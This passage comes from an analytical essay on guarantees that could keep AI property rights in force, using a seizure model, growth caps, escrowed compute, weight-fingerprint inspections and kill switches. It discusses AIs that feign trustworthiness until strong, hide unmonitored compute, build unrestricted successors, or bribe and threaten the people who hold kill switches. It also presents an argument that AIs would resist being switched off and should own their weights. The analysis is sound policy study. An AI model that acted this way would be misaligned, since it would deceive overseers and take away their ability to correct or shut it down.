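Evidence about AI property would also have a selection bias. A government that expected to want the property back would be unlikely to let AIs own it, so the first countries to allow AI ownership would be those that feared AIs least. AI property might be quite safe in those countries for years, but that would be little evidence of how other governments would treat it.

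## Which limits and guarantees could keep AI property rights in force

A government that allowed AIs to own property could write the law so that later ministers had less reason to take the property back. Constitutional clauses, compensation rules and limits on taxation would do little to achieve this, because they restrict the state, while the ministers' worry is that the AIs will break their promises once they have more economic power. An effective guarantee would have to change what ministers expect the AIs to do at that point.

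Six limits and guarantees might keep AI property rights in force. Each can be assessed by which quantity in the seizure model it changes, who must keep a promise for it to work, and whether that promise would still hold once the AI holders had become the stronger side.

| Device | What it changes in the model | Who must keep the promise | Does it hold once AIs are strong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on growth and self-improvement | How fast the state's chance of success falls | AI holders and AI developers | Only if people no longer need the cap by then |
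| Wealth without weapons, influence or unmonitored compute | How much power each dollar buys | AI holders | No, and penalties stop deterring well before then |
| Rights granted in stages | The size of each fall | The state, until the last stage | After the last stage the state has nothing left to withhold |
| Lasting human ability to impose costs | What people can still demand later | People, who must be willing to act | Yes, if AIs cannot buy their way out of depending on people |
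| Self-binding that others can check | How far the official can rely on a promise | AI holders and all their successors | Possibly, if what they forfeit grows as they do |
| Votes for AIs | How far AIs can rely on the state | The state | It binds the state and leaves the AIs free |

### Caps on growth

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AIs to improve other AIs. Salib and Goldstein reach much the same limit by asking which human rights AIs should not have. Some American states give people a right to schooling, but an equivalent right for AIs might let them improve themselves so quickly that the payoffs that had made peace attractive would suddenly change. People also have a right to have children, but raising a child takes years of effort, whereas an AI can be copied as easily as a file. AIs with that right could soon outnumber people many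 times over, and if the copies coordinated easily, trade might no longer give them a reason to keep the peace.

The seizure model gives a rough idea of how tight a cap on compute growth would have to be. Suppose every doubling of the AI holders' compute cuts the state's chance of a successful seizure by ten percentage points. In the endless example, that chance can fall by only 1.2 points in the first year, even if the holders hand over everything they earn, so their compute could grow by about 9 per cent. By the seventeenth year the chance can fall by 6.6 points, which allows growth of 58 per cent. The right cap therefore starts tight and loosens. Legislators tend to do the reverse, leaving a new industry alone until they become worried about it.

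In practice, no ministry knows how much its position weakens each time an AI's power doubles, so it would have to cap something it can count, such as chips. An AI that found a better algorithm could still grow stronger without buying more chips.

The cap would also have to cover developers, including foreign ones, because an AI holder that never improved itself could still hire a more capable AI that a company had trained. Salib has argued elsewhere that AIs with goals have their own reasons not to improve themselves rapidly, one being that an AI cannot be sure an improved version would still share its goals. If he is right, AI holders might welcome a cap, provided it also bound their competitors.

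### Wealth without the means of power

Wealth held in government bonds does little to help an AI resist seizure, so a law could let AIs accumulate unlimited wealth but forbid them to buy weapons, political influence or unmonitored compute.

Most AIs that own property would lose nothing from a ban on weapons, but a ban on political spending would leave them less protected against hostile laws. Compute is harder to restrict because they need it to earn income, so the law would have to permit its use and inspect it. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs comprehensive privacy, warning that AIs could use it to hide the development of new capabilities.

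For a finance ministry, purely defensive weapons are among the worst an AI holder could own, even though they can reassure other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It discusses "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which would help because they cannot strike first. A simpler version would shut down outside a set area, since a machine can work out where it is more reliably than who started a fight. But guards that never leave the data centre would still stop the police from entering, even though they threaten no neighbours.

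Penalties for breaking these bans deter only if the state is likely enough to carry them out. Suppose that an AI holder would gain the equivalent of three years' output from a secret weapons programme and lose eight to confiscation, and that inspectors catch half of such programmes in time. If the state has a 90 per cent chance of carrying out the confiscation, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.9 × 8 = 3.6 years' output, which exceeds the gain and so deters. Once that chance falls below 75 per cent, the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. At 50 per cent, inspectors would have to catch three programmes in four, and below 37.5 per cent even catching all of them would not be enough.

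Salib and Goldstein's idea of scaling the penalty to the power an AI gained would punish serious breaches more than small ones. It does not help with the worst breaches, because a state can't take more than everything the holder owns.

### Rights in stages

A state could grant AIs property rights in stages, starting with wages and bank accounts and ending with data centres. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late, and Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, recommends extending rights and relaxing constraints as each side shows it can be trusted.

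Extending AI property rights in stages helps by breaking one large fall in the state's power into several small ones and by leaving the state free to stop. That freedom reassures the ministry, but it also makes the AI holders wonder whether the last stage will come. An AI that expects the state to stop at stage four has a reason to break out during stage three.

Stages are also meant to reveal which AIs deserve trust, but they do this badly. Patell and Guest show why with a model of a state that may or may not intend to exploit a future advantage. An aggressive state has at least as much reason as a restrained one to avoid a preventive attack, so it imitates the restrained one until it is strong enough to drop the pretense.

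Suppose the official thinks an AI holder is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be untrustworthy and waiting to act. If an untrustworthy holder has a one in five chance of giving itself away at each stage, her confidence that the holder is trustworthy rises from 50 to 71 per cent after four stages without incident. She would need eighteen such stages to reach the 98 per cent confidence required when the state's power falls suddenly. An untrustworthy AI that plans well would never give itself away, so her confidence would stay at 50 per cent however many stages it passed.

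### What people could still threaten

AIs that held property and had become too powerful for the police to control might still keep their agreements if people could harm them badly enough. For example, people might control the electricity grid or employ the only technicians able to repair the chips.

In the model, a threat to stop the AI holders' output has the same effect as trade income. If half the output survives a seizure, the state prefers waiting to seizing once people can count on 38 per cent of the output indefinitely. It would therefore be enough for people to be able to stop at least 38 per cent of the output, if the holders would pay its full value to prevent the stoppage. If the holders would pay only half its value, people would have to be able to stop about three-quarters.

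People would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Cutting the power to AI-run hospitals would hurt patients first, and AI holders would know it. Patell and Guest consider removing the decision through "automatic degradation", in which a mechanism locks or destroys important assets as soon as it detects a breach. In their toy example, a kill switch cuts the power to military data centres if the United States launches a first strike.

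The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partly automatic penalty. Any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of a serious breach, and sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany invoked this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month over Russian and Chinese objections. The rule is a precedent for an automatic penalty, but not for one that restrained a stronger party, because Iran was much weaker than the countries that invoked it.

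A mechanism that nobody can stop might black out a country because of a faulty sensor or a forged signal. If somebody can stop it, an AI that holds property could try to bribe, persuade or threaten that person.

The threat lasts only as long as AI holders depend on people, and they have a strong incentive to end that dependence. A law could require them to buy their electricity from the public grid and forbid them to build their own generators. This too would depend on AI holders keeping a promise, but inspectors could police it much more easily than a ban on research, because power stations are large and take years to build.

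### Promises that others can check

AI holders might bind themselves instead of relying on the police. Patell and Guest examine how a rising party can do this and find two obstacles. The first is the power shift itself, which makes today's penalties look small to the party once it is stronger. The second is that the party's aims may change, which they call type shift. A government that sincerely means to show restraint may lose office, or may come to want dominance once it is within reach.

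They compare four ways of making a promise costly, which look like this for an AI holder:

| Kind of cost | When the AI holder pays it | Does it restrain a holder that would rather break its promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
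| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund for keeping the promise | Yes, if the refund is at least as large as the gain |

If an AI holder gave half its profits to children's hospitals, the gift would be a sunk cost. It might be sincere, but a holder planning to take over the electricity supply would willingly give the same amount to avoid seizure.

The refund would have to be very large. In the example with no end date, the state can claim 8.9 periods' worth of output today but only 2.9 after the shift, so AI holders that had promised to keep honouring the old claim would gain 6 periods' worth by breaking the promise. To deter them, they would have to stand to lose at least that much, which is 60 per cent of the value of everything they own.

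Patell and Guest suggest holding such a deposit in escrow, where an independent party returns it only if the depositor keeps its promise. They raise three difficulties. The depositor could wait for its refund and then break the promise. A sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a party that powerful AI had made rich. And a strong enough depositor could take the deposit back by force.

Their most promising candidate for the deposit is compute, because its owner can go on using it. The United States could keep AI chips in a country it does not control, run them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. An AI holder could likewise keep its chips in buildings run by its own government. The state's chance of seizing them would then stay high however rich the holder became, so the preventive motive would largely disappear. But the opportunistic motive would grow, because the state would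 already control the buildings. A neutral country would be a safer host if it had instructions to destroy the chips after a breach and never hand them over, since neither side could then gain from cheating.

Type shift, the risk that a party's intentions will change, is harder to put a value on. Patell and Guest show that a rival should hold back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm it would suffer from a preventive war divided by the harm of being overrun. If war would do the rival 30 units of harm and being overrun would do it 100, it can tolerate a 30 per cent chance. They are fairly hopeful about restraint when rivals doubt that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage, or that it would use one to overrun them. But the less an attack would harm the attacker, the smaller the risk needed to justify it, and a seizure would cause the ministry only a week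 or two of disruption. If that disruption counts as 2 on the same scale, the ministry can tolerate only a 2 per cent chance.

AI property holders may be able to give more assurance about their future behaviour than governments, whose ministers can change at the next election. An AI's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. An inspector could check that nobody had altered the weights by comparing their digital fingerprint with that of a version that had already passed inspection.

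But the inspector would still have to know that the approved version was safe, and developers cannot yet reliably make AIs refuse harmful requests. The state would also need to know that no other version was running in a data centre it did not know about, which might mean tracking most of the chips in the country. And the AI might help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider training each version to refuse such help unless the successor inherits the restriction. They point out that this would be technically very difficult and could permanently lock in a badly chosen restriction.

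The ability to make binding promises would not always favour peace. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs that can commit themselves before they bargain, all at once or piece by piece, for instance by handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow a known rule. A commitment can depend on what the other side has committed to. One AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if the other refuses. It might also stop receiving information about the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. The two AIs can end up committed to incompatible demands.

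An AI holder with these abilities could bind itself to a cap on its own growth. It could also bind itself to wipe its data centres if anyone seized them, which would reduce what a seizure could yield. DiGiovanni's model assumes that commitments are already fully credible and that no party has private information. The ministry would first have to be convinced that the AI's commitments were credible, and it would rely on human inspectors to judge the evidence, who may understand a neural network much less well than another AI would.

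### Votes, vetoes and a separate state

Goldstein suggests that AIs might take part in democratic institutions, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. Some scholars extend this finding to civil wars. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that humans and AIs would have an obvious border to respect.

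Salib and Goldstein describe two views of political rights. If votes mainly decide who gets public money, then giving AIs votes is a zero-sum concession, and people would be tempted to withdraw it. If votes mainly protect other rights, AIs might need them to stop a future parliament from taxing away their property. They leave the question open, partly because foreign companies keep their property without a vote.

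On either view, votes strengthen the state's promise to AIs but not the AIs' promise to the state. They also give AI holders a new source of power. If every copy of an AI had a vote, a holder could create a majority by copying itself, so the law would have to fix the AIs' share of seats in advance. The democratic peace does little to reassure the ministry either, because a parliament can cancel an AI's title without going to war. A separate AI state would be worse for the ministry than AI citizens, since the ministry could not reach assets in Antarctica, and a government that saw AIs preparing to leave would have a reason to expropriate them first.

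AI holders could instead make their own promise more believable by giving the state a say in AI-owned companies, much as European elites made theirs believable by extending the vote. In 2025, the American government took a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A golden share in every large AI holder could let the state veto purchases of power stations or transfers of chips out of the country. The veto would work as long as the people who build power stations and ship chips refused to proceed without the state's consent.

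### Inalienable ownership

The philosopher Sekatskaya proposes nearly the opposite of these limits. She argues that a very capable AI would want to overthrow people mainly because they can switch it off. Her "Synthetic Social Contract" would make deleting such an AI a crime and give it ownership of its weights and of the compute it needs to exist. These rights would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity.

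If she is right about the motive, her proposal would make an attack by AIs less likely, and so also a pre-emptive seizure by a state that expected one. It is less helpful against preventive seizure, because an AI with inalienable compute could not give up its chips, just as people can't sell themselves into slavery. It could not hand some over to calm a nervous government, place them in escrow or accept a rule that let the state confiscate them, which are the main concessions a rising party can make to avert an attack.

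The period just before the right took effect would also be dangerous. Suppose the law worked so well that police officers would refuse to enforce a seizure after 1 January. In the two-period example, the state seizes if its chance of success is about to fall from 90 per cent to below 80, whether chips or a new law cause the fall. The ministry would therefore have reason to seize in December.

Sekatskaya would also judge AIs by their conduct, as courts judge people without inspecting their brains. This is an attractive principle of justice, but without inspections the ministry could only guess what a data centre was doing and might seize one on suspicion alone.

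She offers several reasons why an AI would stay loyal once it was safe. It might have absorbed human values and want to keep them, just as most people would refuse a pill that stopped them caring about babies. It would need human power grids and supply chains. Other AIs would share an interest in stopping any one of them from taking over. This last reason might persuade the official, because the state would be more likely to succeed in enforcing the law against any one AI if the others helped police it. But the argument would not work if the AIs shared an interest in resisting the state, and a right that protects all of them from the state gives them that interest.

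Sekatskaya also argues that people cannot permanently control an agent faster and more intelligent than themselves. An official who believed this would be more alarmed, concluding that the state would never have more power over AIs than it has now.

A narrow version of the right would avoid most of these problems. If an AI holder needs 100 chips to run and owns 10,000, making the 100 inalienable would protect its existence, which is Sekatskaya's main concern, while leaving the other 9,900 available for escrow, sale or confiscation. The state would lose almost nothing by always honouring this right. The 9,900 would need some other protection.

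### Whether a cap needs a guarantee of its own

Nearly every device so far depends on a further promise. A cap on growth is a bargain about power, because AI holders that accept it agree to be weaker than they could be. If the ministry cannot trust them to share their output when they are strong, it seems to have no better reason to trust them to respect the cap. An inspection system would have to guarantee the cap, something else would have to guarantee that the AIs admitted the inspectors, and so on without end. Goldstein's doubts about bargains over self-improvement and off-switches suggest the same problem.

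The best reply is that a cap changes the size of the remaining promises. In the endless example, suppose the AI holders hand over all of this period's output and promise to treat the state next period as if it were still as strong as it is now. How much the official has to take on trust depends on how far the state's chance is about to fall from 90 per cent.

| Fall in the state's chance next period | Value the state must take on trust, in periods of output | How sure the official must be that the holders will keep their promise |
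|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 5.88 | 98% |
| 10 points | 0.88 | 88% |
| 5 points | 0.38 | 76% |
| 2 points | 0.08 | 39% |
| 1 point | 0 | No trust needed |

When the state loses only one point of power, it will still be strong enough next year to extract everything it is waiting for. A decline spread over 18 periods therefore need never trigger a seizure, even though the parties in the model do not trust each other.

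Even an imperfect cap can help. If a cap meant to limit the fall to one point allowed a fall of five, it would still reduce what the state had to take on trust from nearly six years' output to less than five months'.

The reply also shows that the chain of guarantees can stop at the state's own strength, which backs the cap in its first year. If the AI holders break the rules that year and the state finds out, an attempt to seize their assets still has a 90 per cent chance of success. Later the state becomes too weak to punish a breach, so the objection succeeds against any cap that has to last until then, but not against one that can safely expire while the state can still enforce it.

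Whether such a cap exists depends on what people will have left to live on after it expires. It also depends on power shifting gradually, because a cap on chips offers no protection if a single discovery suddenly cuts the state's chance of success by 60 percentage points.

### A cap and trade income together

Suppose that half the output of AI-held assets would survive a seizure, and that people earn 20 per cent of the output by trading with the AI holders, however weak the state becomes. The other figures are those of the endless example. Seizing at once is worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 4.4. If the state's chance of a successful seizure were about to collapse, waiting would be worth at most 1 this period and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 afterwards, 2.8 in total, so the state would seize. To prevent this, trade alone would have to bring people about 38 per cent of the output.

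A cap could be combined with taxes on the AI holders that bring people's total share to 60 per cent of output while the cap lasts. The holders would keep 40 per cent, so their property would be worth having. The state's chance could then fall by up to 3.6 points in the first year, and by slightly more each year after that, without giving the state reason to expropriate. In the ministry's case that chance fell by an average of 4 points a year, so the cap would need to slow the decline only in the first two years.

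After nine years, the state's chance of a successful seizure can be down to 42 per cent. A seizure is then worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.42 − 0.1 = 2, the same as the income that people will go on earning from trade. The cap and the special taxes can then end. Even if the state's chance dropped to zero the next day, it would have no reason to regret having waited.

The AI holders have reason to respect the cap while it lasts. At the start, obeying it is worth about 5.5 to them. Secretly breaking it would be worth 7.6 if nobody noticed, because they could stop paying the special taxes a year later. If the state noticed in time, it would seize their property, leaving them with an expected value of at most 1. They therefore do better to obey as long as the state has at least a 31 per cent chance of catching them in time. In the last two years the state would no longer carry out its threat to seize, but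 by then a single payment of about 86 per cent of one year's output would cover everything the state still stood to lose.

These results depend heavily on the two quantities that trade determines.

| Output that survives a seizure | People's income from trade | Largest safe fall in the first year | How long the cap must last | State's chance when the cap can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 3.6 points | 9 years | 42% |
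| 50% | 10% | 3.6 points | 11 years | 22% |
| 50% | None | 3.6 points | 13 years | 2% |
| 64% | 20% | 0.6 points | 24 years | 33% |

Without trade income, the cap has to bind the AI holders until the state has almost no power left, and the chain of guarantees has no end point. With a trade income of 20 per cent, the state can lift the cap while it still has a 40 per cent chance of winning a fight. The cap ends only modestly earlier, but the holders no longer have to keep a promise that nobody could enforce.

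The last row shows what happens if the state finds a better AI to run the assets it seizes. If more than about 68 per cent of the output would survive seizure, no cap could slow the rise in AI power enough to remove the state's incentive. The state would gain more by seizing than by taking 60 per cent of the output forever, even if its power never declined, so its motive would be opportunistic. The AI holders could respond only by paying more or by making themselves harder to replace.

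How long the cap must last also depends on how much of the output the holders keep. If they kept half instead of 40 per cent, the cap would have to last 16 years instead of nine. The cap could be shorter if a seizure would end growth. If output rose by 5 per cent a year under peace and stopped rising after a seizure, two years would be enough.

Sudden leaps in AI ability remain a danger, but a smaller one. In the original example, which had no end date, the state would seize AI property if there was a one-in-fifty chance that its power was about to collapse. Here, if the AI holders handed over their whole output for the year, the state could tolerate a one-in-five chance of a total collapse of its power in the first year and about a one-in-three chance in the fifth.
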